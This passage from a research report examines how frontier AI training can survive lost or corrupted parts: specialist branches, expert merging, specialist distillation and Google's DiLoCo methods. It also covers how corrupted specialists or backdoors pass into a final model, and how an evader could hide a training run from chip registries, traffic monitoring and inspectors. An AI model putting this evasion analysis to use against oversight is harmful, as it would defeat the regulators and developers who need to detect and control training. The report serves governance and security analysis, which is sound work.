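Specialisation was essential. When the team divided the same text at random among eight models, the group scored 17.4, worse than the single ordinary model. Li and colleagues suspect that the randomly divided models made the same mistakes, so combining them corrected few of those mistakes.

Specialisation also makes each branch harder to replace. When the researchers removed the specialist for a field and tested the others on that field, average perplexity rose from 17.2 to 26.6, and it rose further when the seed model had not seen the field. The rest of the group remained usable. A corrupted specialist is harder to outvote than a corrupted generalist, because the weighting gives it the most influence in its own field. The developer can remove it, but doing so loses everything it learned from its own data and leaves only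 what the seed model learned.

Weight averaging combines the specialists into a single model of the original size, which takes much less compute to run than the full group. The developer averages each weight across all the specialists, either equally or with some given more influence. At 1.3 billion weights, a well-chosen weighted average reached a perplexity of 13.4, almost as good as the full group, while an equal average reached 18.0 (lower is better). Averaging did poorly on unfamiliar text at 125 million weights but beat the ordinary model at all the larger sizes.

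Averaging models' weights works only if the models share a substantial amount of training. When Li and colleagues trained all the specialists from the same random starting weights, without first training a shared seed model, the averaged model had a perplexity in the thousands. Averaging worked best when the seed model received 60 to 70 per cent of the total compute, so most of the training still took place in a single run, without the protection of parallel branches.

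If a branch is lost before averaging, the developer can average the others. The K2 Team merged its five specialists within minutes, so repeating the step takes little time. Corruption in one branch affects weights throughout the merged model, and nobody can remove it from the finished average. But a developer that has kept the original branches can calculate a new average without the bad one. The calculation involves no training, so a second team can repeat it independently and compare the results. The seed model is a much more serious single point of failure than the merging step.

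### Separately trained experts in one network

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to some of them. Developers normally train all the parts together. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) describes how to build such a model from separately trained models. The method uses parts of each model as experts and averages the remaining layers. It then trains the whole network jointly, so the combined model again depends on a single run.

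*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids joint training. Its method is designed for organisations, such as hospitals, that cannot share their data, but its structure also limits damage. Each organisation trains one expert alongside a frozen copy of the same public model. All the experts therefore learn to work with that model, so developers can combine them later. Each expert also comes with its own part of the router.

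This makes it possible to remove a branch cleanly. Removing the expert trained on news made the model worse at writing news but barely changed its other skills. Removing an expert trained on poisoned documents would completely remove their influence, because no other part of the network would have learned from them. The method reduced performance only slightly. A model with four experts averaged 47.8 on 24 tasks, compared with 46.3 for a conventional mixture-of-experts model with the same compute and half the data. With all the data and twice the compute, the conventional model reached 51.5.

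FlexOlmo does not protect the public model, on which every expert depends. In the full version with eight datasets, the public model trained on 1 trillion tokens and the additional training used 400 billion in total, so about 70 per cent of the training tokens went into the public model.

The same approach needed changes for post-training. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found in *Train Separately, Merge Together* that experts performed much worse when the shared layers stayed frozen throughout. They suggest that post-training has to change broader behaviour, such as how the model directs its attention, while pre-training mostly adds knowledge. They therefore let each branch adjust more of the shared layers at each stage and averaged the resulting versions of those layers. They then trained a new router on 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data.

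One experiment added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a model of 7 billion weights. The combined model scored 49.1, up from 31.3 for the initial model. A single model retrained on all the new data scored 47.8 without mid-training and 50.5 with it. Simply averaging the branches' weights gave a much lower score of 36.9 when the branches had no mid-training. With mid-training, the branches' weights had diverged so much that their average scored 6.5.

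The team also tested the model after adding each expert, which gives an idea of how losing a branch would affect it. Adding the safety expert raised the model's score on safety tests from 74.9 to 94.0. Its scores for mathematics and tool use changed by less than half a point, and its code score rose slightly. Without the safety expert, a developer would still have a capable model but might not want to release it.

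To replace a corrupted expert, the developer has to retrain only that expert and the router. This is less straightforward than in FlexOlmo because the bad branch has also contributed to the averaged layers. The developer therefore has to merge the sound branches again, which requires having kept a separate copy of each. A faulty router could send questions to the wrong experts and damage every skill at once, but it is small and takes little compute to retrain.

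### Specialist distillation

In 2026, several developers turned to specialist distillation for large models, in which they train several specialist models and then use those models' outputs to teach a single model. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes a three-stage version called multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to combine the skills of several specialist models in one model. Engineers first fine-tune a base model on a broad range of tasks. They then make copies and train each with reinforcement learning in one field, such as mathematics or software engineering. These runs are independent and can take place in parallel. In the last stage, the original fine-tuned model becomes the student and the specialists become its teachers. The student generates an answer, and the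 specialist for that field calculates the probability it would have given each possible token at each point in the answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities closer to the specialist's.

The measure of the difference is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

difference = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the student's probability for a possible next token, q is the specialist's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. If the student gives two tokens a 50% chance each and the specialist gives them 90% and 10%, the difference is 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.51. It is zero when their probabilities match. The student gets a correction for every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning usually gives one score for a whole answer.

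Ma, Wei and colleagues at Xiaomi and Peking University compared this method with the alternatives on a model with 30 billion weights. They trained specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, then measured how much of the specialists' improvement the combined model retained.

| Method | Specialists' improvement retained |
|---|---|
| Specialist distillation | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning on all fields together | 88% |
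| Adding up the specialists' changes to the weights | 86% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning on one field after another | 78% |
| Plain weight averaging | 33% |

Dividing the work did not make the final model worse than training it on everything together. The method also worked on MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion weights. There, the student matched or beat its teachers on five of seven benchmarks. The researchers were testing their own proposal, but DeepSeek came to a similar view. For DeepSeek-V4, it replaced the previous version's mixed reinforcement learning stage with distillation of more than ten specialists into one model.

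Other developers have used fewer or more specialists. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with two, one for reasoning and tasks that require independent action, and the other for safety and conversation. The model in *Motif 3* (2026) learned from seven specialists, and the one in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) learned from twelve.

*Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026), however, found in tests at three model sizes that a student with several teachers did no better than one taught by the best single specialist. The student with several teachers gained little from the mathematics specialist because feedback on instruction following varied much more and dominated the training. Scaling down the stronger feedback helped. One specialist can therefore limit what a student learns from the others even when it works properly, and a faulty specialist might do the same.

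Ma, Wei and colleagues point out that if one specialist's training fails, the others' training continues undisturbed. The developer can repeat the failed run, use an older version of that specialist or release the model without the extra skill. After distillation, losing a specialist hardly matters, because the student model has already learned from it.

A corrupted specialist is more dangerous, because the student learns to imitate it. Beam's developer had a chance to catch visible damage, because it could evaluate both specialists before combining them. The developer of Motif 3 switched off the automatic grading of answers during distillation, so the student learned only from the specialists' probabilities. Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5 uses grades at this stage, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026). It also includes a frozen copy of the student among the teachers, to limit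 unwanted changes. Xiaomi added these features to improve the model, but they would also give the student some guidance that does not come from a corrupted specialist. They would be less useful against a backdoor, which the distillation prompts might never trigger.

The distillation run is a new single point of failure, because every skill has to pass through it near the end of the project. It can also be unstable. DeepSeek reports that a version that needs fewer computing resources, using only the probability of the token the student chose, often caused unstable training, so the company compares the full set of probabilities. RAND's *Exploring Parallel Development in the Context of Agile Acquisition* finds a similar weak point in military projects. It recommends that planners explicitly manage how the separately developed parts fit together and assign clear responsibility for integration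 and testing.

The developer can repeat a failed distillation if it has kept the specialists and the student's starting checkpoint. Distillation is also fairly quick. In the comparison by Ma, Wei and colleagues, the student came close to the specialists' level in two of the fields after roughly 25,000 to 30,000 examples, while mixed reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each field. Storage is no great obstacle either. At two bytes per weight, Solar Open 2's twelve specialists, with 250 billion weights each, would need about 6 terabytes, less than a tenth of the upper limit for one full Llama 3 checkpoint.

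Copies of the specialists help little if the base model is corrupt, because they all descend from it. Specialists with different origins would reduce this risk but be harder to combine. Ma, Wei and colleagues found that a common origin is critical for stable distillation. A likely reason, given in *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), is that a student has more trouble learning from a teacher that favours different tokens at the same point in a text. The five specialists in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) went through quite different post-training but came from the same base model, so the researchers could average their weights first and then use the specialists as teachers.

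The models in a voting ensemble can come from different bases. A developer worried about its base model could train a second, smaller one on separately sourced data, with different code and staff, and compare the two models' answers. If the second model took a fifth of the compute, the flagship would fall about seven weeks behind. The smaller model could not replace the flagship, but unexplained disagreements between the two might reveal corruption that specialists from the same base would all inherit.

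## Does spreading one run over several sites protect it?

Spreading a run over several sites keeps one fire or power cut from destroying all its machines. But losing one site may still stop the run, because with the usual training method every site has to wait for all the others. Google has developed a family of methods called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) that reduce this dependence. With these methods, losing a site disrupts the run much less, but a corrupted site can still damage the whole run.

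### Why one failed part stops ordinary training

Ordinary large-scale training relies on data parallelism, in which several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process a different share of the text. At every step, the groups average their gradients and adjust their weights by the same amount, so the copies stay identical. No group can start the next step without the average, so one broken chip can stop a synchronous run.

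Distance adds to the problem, because the groups exchange so much data. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated this exchange for a model with 5 billion weights and steps of one second. To spend 95 per cent of their time computing, two data centres would need a connection of 113 gigabits a second, and eight would need 198 gigabits a second.

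### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed that the sites exchange updates only once every few hundred steps. Training repeats the following cycle:

1. Every site loads the same shared weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the data.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved and sends the differences.
4. The system averages the differences and uses the result to update the shared weights.

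For k sites, with shared weights w at the start of the cycle and weights wᵢ at site i after H steps, the average is:

average change = (1/k) × Σ (wᵢ − w)

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and four sites move it to 1.02, 1.04, 1.06 and 1.04. The average change is 0.04, so plain averaging would set the shared weight to 1.04. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries some of the movement from earlier cycles into the next one. With a single cycle and no momentum, the method would average separately trained models once at the end. Repeating the cycle keeps the copies from drifting too far apart.

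*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) explains that each copy of the model ideally trains on chips that are close together. Only the occasional exchange between copies then has to cross a slow connection.

In the main experiment, Douillard, Feng and colleagues first trained a model with 150 million weights in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. Eight groups of chips then continued training it for 64,000 steps, exchanging updates every 500 steps. The final perplexity (lower is better) was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training that used the same time and computation but communicated 500 times as much. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent.

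*OpenDiLoCo* (2024), an independent replication, had slightly less favourable results. It used a model of the same size, and also trained across three countries at once. Its DiLoCo run matched ordinary training only at the end, after 88,000 steps, whereas the original had caught up by about step 64,000.

### Streaming DiLoCo

The original method sends less data overall, but it sends it all at once, and the sites wait idle until the exchange finishes. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes. They divided the model into fragments and synchronised these in turn. With two fragments and H = 100, for example, one is synchronised at steps 100 and 200, and the other at steps 150 and 250. They also let the sites keep training while the data travelled, and they compressed each number in the exchange to four bits.

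In simulations of models with 1 billion to 100 billion weights, distributed training needed a connection of 1 to 5 gigabits a second to keep the chips computing 95 per cent of the time, while ordinary training needed 100 to 300 gigabits a second. In actual training runs with two copies of the model and up to 4 billion weights, distributed training produced models about as good as those from ordinary training.

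The changes seem to depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) let training continue during the exchange but did not divide the model into fragments. Its runs with 1.5 billion weights broke down after about 500 to 900 steps, depending on the settings. The paper suggests that dividing the model is crucial for stability.

Streaming DiLoCo made it practical to connect distant sites, but every site still had to take part in every exchange, so one failure could stop them all.

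### Decoupled DiLoCo

Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes that requirement. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own speed. A separate program, the syncer, collects fragments from the learners, averages them and sends back the result. Each update needs only a minimum number of learners, which was one in most of the experiments. If the syncer has time to spare, it waits briefly for others. Learners that have processed more text get more weight in the average.

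After a short absence, a learner resumes with slightly outdated weights and receives the updates it missed. After a longer one, it copies the weights and optimiser state from another learner, which keeps training during the transfer.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this by simulating failures in clusters with far more chips than the thousands they used. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, which is close to the rate for the 1,024-GPU job at Meta but nearly six times the rate in the Llama 3 run. Under their assumption, a chip would fail every three and a half minutes in a cluster of 150,000 chips, and every 26 seconds in a cluster of 1.2 million.

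The table gives the share of the cluster's time that went into useful training, after accounting for the loss from missing chips. Elastic training, which Google used for Gemini 2.5, drops failed groups of chips.

| Simulated chips | Ordinary training | Elastic training | Four learners | Eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 96% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 89% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 82% | 88% |
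| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 73% | 80% |

With 1.2 million chips, a run that would take 50 days without failures would take 57 days with eight learners and 86 with elastic training. Using eight learners helps because each has an eighth of the chips, so it fails an eighth as often, and its failure does not interrupt the other seven. At 150,000 chips, closer to the size of today's flagship runs, elastic training reaches 88 per cent of the failure-free speed, which leaves much less to gain from splitting the run.

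The failures did little harm to the model. The team trained a model with 5 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens, using eight learners and with failures at the rate of a 1.2-million-chip cluster. The model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training without failures. A mixture-of-experts model gave similar results. In separate comparisons without failures, the DiLoCo models scored 0.8 to 2.1 points lower on image tests at 2, 5 and 9 billion weights.

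After light post-training, the 5-billion-weight DiLoCo model that had gone through the failures scored 18.3 on a knowledge test, while the ordinary model scored 21.4. The DiLoCo model did better in mathematics, scoring 28.7 against 23.8. The team considers the two comparable overall, which is reasonable for models of this size, but the drop in knowledge would deserve attention in a flagship model. Quality also fell slightly when the team used 16 learners instead of eight.

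Never waiting for slower learners can also hurt performance. In a test with two types of chip running at different speeds, the syncer at first accepted updates from whichever learner was ready. This kept the chips busy all the time, but the average image score fell to 25.7, from 37.6 when every learner waited for the others. Adding the short waiting period raised the score to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

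The team also trained a model with 12 billion weights on eight learners in four regions of the United States. Training ran about as fast as with all the chips in one place, while ordinary training over the same connections was more than ten times slower. The researchers call this comparison somewhat contrived, since a developer planning an ordinary multi-site run would install much faster links.

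### A run on four sites loses one

Suppose a training run needs 40 days on four equal sites. If one site goes offline, a synchronous run stops, while an asynchronous run, such as one using Decoupled DiLoCo, continues at three quarters of its capacity. If the site is lost permanently, engineers can restart the synchronous run on the other three. In this example, the restart takes two days.

| What happens to the fourth site | Delay if synchronous | Delay if asynchronous |
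|---|---|---|
| Power cut from day 20 to day 28 | 8 days | 2 days |
| Destroyed on day 20 | 8.7 days | 6.7 days |
| Destroyed on day 36 | 3.3 days | 1.3 days |

During the power cut, the asynchronous run completes six days' worth of work in eight days, so it finishes two days late. If the site never returns, the delay depends on how much work is left. With R days of work remaining and a share f of the capacity gone, it is:

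delay = R × f ÷ (1 − f)

On day 20, this gives 20 × 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 6.7 days. Asynchronous training saves the two days engineers would need to restart the run, but it cannot make up for the missing chips. Elastic training could also shorten the restart considerably if the sites have fast enough connections.

Losing a site late in the run does less damage than losing one early, because the surviving sites keep the progress. Each has a full copy of the model that is at most a few dozen steps out of date. In the earlier example of a fire with daily off-site copies, the developer lost up to a day of training. Here it loses a few steps of one site's work. The developer still needs checkpoints in case several sites fail together. Engineers also have to reassign the lost site's remaining training data, or the model will never be trained on it.

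Spreading a synchronous run over several sites can make interruptions more likely. If each site has a 5 per cent chance of a serious outage during the run, and outages are independent, the chance of at least one outage across four sites is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 per cent. A synchronous run on four sites is then almost four times as likely to be interrupted as a run on one. An asynchronous run would stop completely only if all four sites were down at once, and the chance of that is at most about six in a million. The chance is much higher if a single fault, such as a bad software update, can take down all four.

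DiLoCo also makes lost capacity easier to replace, because the new chips can be elsewhere and of a different type. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this by training a 2-billion-weight model on four learners and adding four more for part of the run. The extra learners cut training time by 25 per cent. Ordinary training gained nothing from the extra chips because of the time needed to bring them in. A developer that lost a site could therefore rent several smaller clusters, even if no single replacement were large enough.

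### Corrupted sites and other new weak points

These methods handle a missing site much better than a corrupted one. In the earlier example, four sites moved a weight by 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.04. If a fault or an attacker changes the last figure to 0.80, the average rises from 0.04 to 0.23, and all four sites continue from the wrong value. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the syncer updates every part of the model once every 24 steps, so the damage would spread quickly.

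Google's method for combining updates offers some protection, although its purpose is to keep training stable with many learners. For most of the model, the syncer averages the length of the updates separately from their direction. One enormous update therefore cannot determine the direction of the combined change, but it can still make that change much too large. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested learners that crashed or fell behind, but not learners that sent corrupted updates.

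Corruption may also be harder to notice than in ordinary training. DiLoCo's copies are supposed to differ between exchanges, so comparing hashes of the weights works only within a site or immediately after an exchange. Comparing the directions of the updates would not help much either. The team found that updates from healthy learners are nearly at right angles to one another, so an unusual direction does not indicate corruption.

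Decoupled DiLoCo records which learners contributed to each update and when, so engineers can repeat a run exactly. If they repeated a suspicious period on trusted machines, any difference in the weights would point to a hardware fault or to tampering with the calculations. This would take as much computation as the original period, and it would not reveal poisoned data.

More sites also mean more staff with physical access and more buildings to guard. Each site holds a complete copy of the weights, which makes them harder to destroy but gives thieves more places to steal them from. The syncer is another weak point because everything passes through it. It is cheap to duplicate and guard because it is small and runs on ordinary processors, but anyone who controlled it could alter the model at every site.

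The connections between sites can be long. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites a proposal by Sevilla and Troynikov to link 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. A cut cable would be a serious problem for synchronous training. With DiLoCo, a site can continue alone for a while. Exchanging updates only every 1,000 steps gives slightly worse results, which suggests that a short break would do little damage.

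### Multi-site and decentralised training

The danger from a corrupted site depends greatly on who runs the site. In multi-site training, one developer can choose the staff, inspect the machines and disconnect a site it no longer trusts. A decentralised project has less control over its contributors' machines, and some projects aim to let anyone join.

Kryś and colleagues describe how this could work without a central authority. The machines would coordinate directly with one another, and newcomers could contribute without approval. Participants would check each other's work using cryptographic proofs. If a machine failed, the network would reorganise itself, and a replacement could get what it needed from the other machines. As of 2025, no training project was fully decentralised, and most networks still relied on a central server or an organisation that assigned the work.

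A network of this kind would be hard to shut down, but a saboteur could easily enter it, so its safety would depend on how well participants could check contributions. A proof that a machine performed the agreed calculation does not show that its training data was harmless.

Decentralised projects are also much smaller than flagship runs. Kryś and colleagues found that models with about 10 billion weights, trained across continents over the internet, performed worse than similar models trained in the ordinary way, though they note that the developers mainly wanted to show that such training was possible. The largest published DiLoCo-based run is now Covenant-72B, a model with about 73 billion weights trained by participants who did not have to trust one another. According to Rahman, it matched Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, with far less training text. Covenant-72B used about 4.8 ×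 10²³ arithmetic operations, roughly one-eightieth of the computation used for Llama 3's largest model.

### What outsiders can detect

Outsiders can use electricity consumption and satellite images to find a data centre large enough for a flagship run. Dividing the run between four or five large sites changes little, since each site is still visible. Rahman, at MIRI, examined whether a developer could avoid detection by using many very small sites instead. This would still be multi-site training, because one developer would control all the sites.

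MIRI has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs to be registered. Rahman simulated a developer that keeps every site below the registration threshold and links the sites through ordinary 100-megabit-per-second internet connections.

The simulation first calculates how much arithmetic the chips perform, then subtracts the losses from working apart:

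useful compute = total compute × sync factor × compression factor × divergence factor

The sync factor covers the loss from infrequent exchanges, usually 2 to 10 per cent. Compressing the updates causes a loss of about 1 per cent. The divergence factor is the most important. It falls from 0.90 to 0.15 as the number of copies grows, because averaging becomes less effective. Some of the largest configurations divide each model between sites, which adds a further loss.

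A small site also has too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more text than is efficient. For a run of 10²⁵ operations, the chips actually perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵, and the resulting model is only as good as one from an efficient ordinary run of 6.4 × 10²⁴.

| Useful compute | Comparison | Sites | Hardware cost | Efficient ordinary run of equal quality |
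|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Limit in MIRI's proposal | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | Threshold in the EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 (estimate) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ | GPT-5 (estimate) | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | Threshold in California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

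Many companies could afford to evade the lower thresholds, though costs then rise steeply. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations multiplies the hardware cost by more than 120 but improves quality only as much as roughly tripling the compute would.

Rahman's own figures cast doubt on his conclusion that hidden runs could produce models as capable as today's frontier models. The run on the scale of GPT-5 would be only as good as an efficient run slightly smaller than GPT-4's. He argues that the penalty for excess training text is too harsh, because developers often choose smaller models to save money when running them. That is a good argument for moderate cases, but here the model receives 31 times the efficient amount of text.

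The simulation also allows two years for training. Rahman derives this limit from the idea that a run is too long if one started later, with better chips and methods and a larger budget, would overtake it. Two years is realistic only if an agreement has greatly slowed AI progress. At the current pace, the limit is about four and a half months. He finds that a six-month run could still far exceed the legal thresholds, though it would produce a weaker model.

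These estimates rest on experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies. The simulation extends them to up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the precise figures very uncertain above 10²⁶ operations, but is confident that hidden runs could cross the existing thresholds.

Internet traffic would probably not reveal such a network, because each site would need less than 40 megabits a second, below the average for an American home connection, and the data would be encrypted. Kryś and colleagues consider it more promising to monitor how much data rented clusters exchange and with whom, but cloud companies would have to share that information. INTELLECT-1, a decentralised run, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, which leaves little to observe. Slowing everyone's internet connection would make evasion far more expensive, but Rahman rejects this as too great a burden on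 the public.

He favours tracking the chips. A run spread over several sites is inefficient, so it needs more chips and is harder to hide from a registry that covers most of the world's supply. Future chips could also prove their location by how long signals take to reach known servers. But many existing chips lack this function, and a government could hide chips more easily than a company could.

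Rahman also recommends limiting the memory of unregistered clusters to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Otherwise, a developer could train larger models at each site by using older chips that have a lot of memory relative to their speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that this limit would force an evader to use five times as many sites and would nearly double the cost. Rahman's paper estimates a cost increase of only about 50 per cent for a run of 10²⁵ operations.

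Whistleblowers could expose a large network, because hundreds or thousands of sites need many technicians. MIRI expects an evader to need tens of thousands of sites and thinks it could never keep them all secret. This argument is less convincing for smaller runs. Even with five times as many sites, a run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 170, which a fairly small and loyal team could maintain. Rahman expects whistleblower programmes to be much less effective against governments than against companies.

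Inspectors could also visit suspicious sites at short notice, as the United States and Russia did at each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022. Evidence found at one site might lead inspectors to the others. But closing that site, like attacking it, would barely slow an asynchronous run, so Rahman recommends that inspectors coordinate their visits across the whole suspected network.

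## How do frontier developers organise their work now?

Frontier developers spend most of their research compute on experiments, and their best model no longer always comes from their largest run. But they still do flagship runs. OpenAI's record run for GPT-6 Astra was at a single site in Texas, according to Axios. A developer can therefore spread its compute across many experiments and still depend heavily on one run at one site.

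### Experiments, final runs and users

The most detailed estimate of how a leading developer divides its compute is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch started from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. These listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for users, and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion covered only part of the year's research compute, because OpenAI was spreading the cost over several years. Epoch assumed the period was two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. Together with training, this brings spending on compute for research and development (R&D) to $5 billion.

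Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs, meaning those that directly produced the models OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. For GPT-4.5, it used a simple formula:

cost = number of GPUs × hours × price per GPU-hour

Epoch estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. With 65,000 GPUs for 120 days at $2, for example, the run would cost about $375 million. For the other models, Epoch estimated the number of arithmetic operations and converted that into a cost. By these estimates, all the final runs together cost a little under $500 million, or 9.6 per cent of spending on R&D compute.

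By these figures, about 7 per cent of OpenAI's total compute spending went into final training runs, two-thirds into other R&D and the rest into serving users. The total excludes what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

The estimate is rough, partly because the documents dated from September 2024 and projected the last quarter. If OpenAI spread its research costs over four years, R&D compute came to $7 billion and the final runs' share falls to 7 per cent. At the top of every range, GPT-4.5 alone would have cost $1.2 billion, or 24 per cent of the $5 billion, and most of the money would still have gone elsewhere.

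Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares this spending with the estimated cost of training the models the companies released.

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
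|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu's conversion of computing operations into dollars depends on how fast the chips actually run. A run of 10²⁴ operations on chips running at a quarter of their top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second takes about 1.1 million GPU-hours, which costs $2.2 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Outsiders don't know the exact speed or price, so the two repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values.

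Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from one video model, MiniMax's Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent, which is a lower bound because the R&D total still includes what MiniMax spent developing them.

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably do more computation per dollar, because experiments leave chips idle while researchers fix bugs or wait for the next job. If experiments did half as much computation per dollar as final runs, OpenAI's final runs would account for 9.6 per cent of the spending but about 18 per cent of the computation.

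Epoch AI's breakdowns stop in 2025, but it puts OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the company's 2025 budget. If Astra's run occupied 100,000 GPUs for 120 days at $4 per GPU-hour, it cost about $1.2 billion, or a little over 2 per cent of that commitment. The duration and price are guesses, but the run would have taken a large share only if both were far too low.

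Losing a final training run can set a developer back by months, even if the run is a small share of its budget. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works could reproduce a leading model for a fraction of the original cost. A developer repeating its own run would also spend less, because it keeps what its experiments taught it. Repeating the GPT-4.5 run might have cost OpenAI $375 million in a year when it spent $5 billion on R&D. It would also have taken three to five months, and OpenAI would have found the lost time harder to make up than the money.

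### Why GPT-5 was probably smaller than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as its new leading model, but it was probably not the company's largest. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before.

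The main reason was that post-training had become much more productive. Developers previously used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found better ways to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Epoch estimates that with these techniques, a developer could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training performs no better than one with $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training. The factor of ten is approximate, because it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

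OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch thinks this would have taken too long. RL on a larger model is slower and more expensive, it needs many experiments, and someone has to design the training tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and saw this as "a big disaster". These are outsiders' inferences, but they fit the order in which the models appeared.

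GPT-4.5 was a flagship run that disappointed without anyone attacking it. Epoch suspects that OpenAI had hoped to call the result GPT-5. After months of training on tens of thousands of GPUs, the company shifted its effort to a smaller model, which became its best product. A saboteur who destroyed GPT-4.5 just before it was finished might have delayed GPT-5 very little, although neither the saboteur nor OpenAI could have known this at the time. But the large run may have contributed more than its reception suggests, because a developer can use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one.

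### Reinforcement learning on existing models

With RL, a developer can get several leading models out of one pre-training run. In its cost estimate for 2024, Epoch assumed that OpenAI had built five reasoning models, including o1 and a preview of o3, on GPT-4o and its smaller version. Epoch assumed that this extra training took 1 to 30 per cent of the base models' compute. If OpenAI had lost one of those RL runs entirely, it could have started again from a model it was already selling.

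This makes it harder to identify one decisive run. Progress comes in smaller steps, each starting from a finished model that the developer has stored and deployed. These steps still depend on a common base model, as in specialist distillation.

The steps themselves are getting larger. Epoch cites one estimate that RL compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it starts at 1 per cent of pre-training compute, it catches up after eight months. Each increase after that is about as expensive as enlarging the whole run, so Epoch expected growth at that pace to last little more than a year. It also predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. Astra's record run confirms this, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". A large RL run can become as hard to replace as a large pre-training run used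 to be.

RL runs can also stop for reasons that hardly affect pre-training. During RL the model acts, often with tools and code it has written, so its own behaviour can become a security problem. OpenAI's account of its summer pause, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes stopping RL and tool use but does not mention pre-training.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Under such a rule, a developer with only one large RL run would have to wait for a decision on that run before making any further progress.

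### One run across several sites

OpenAI used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5 because no single cluster was big enough. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, said this in a company discussion of the project and mentioned fault tolerance as a requirement for the next tenfold increase. Kryś and colleagues count the run as multi-site training. The distance between the clusters is less certain, because Epoch based its GPU count on evidence about one Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. The distance matters because clusters on the same campus could easily lose power together.

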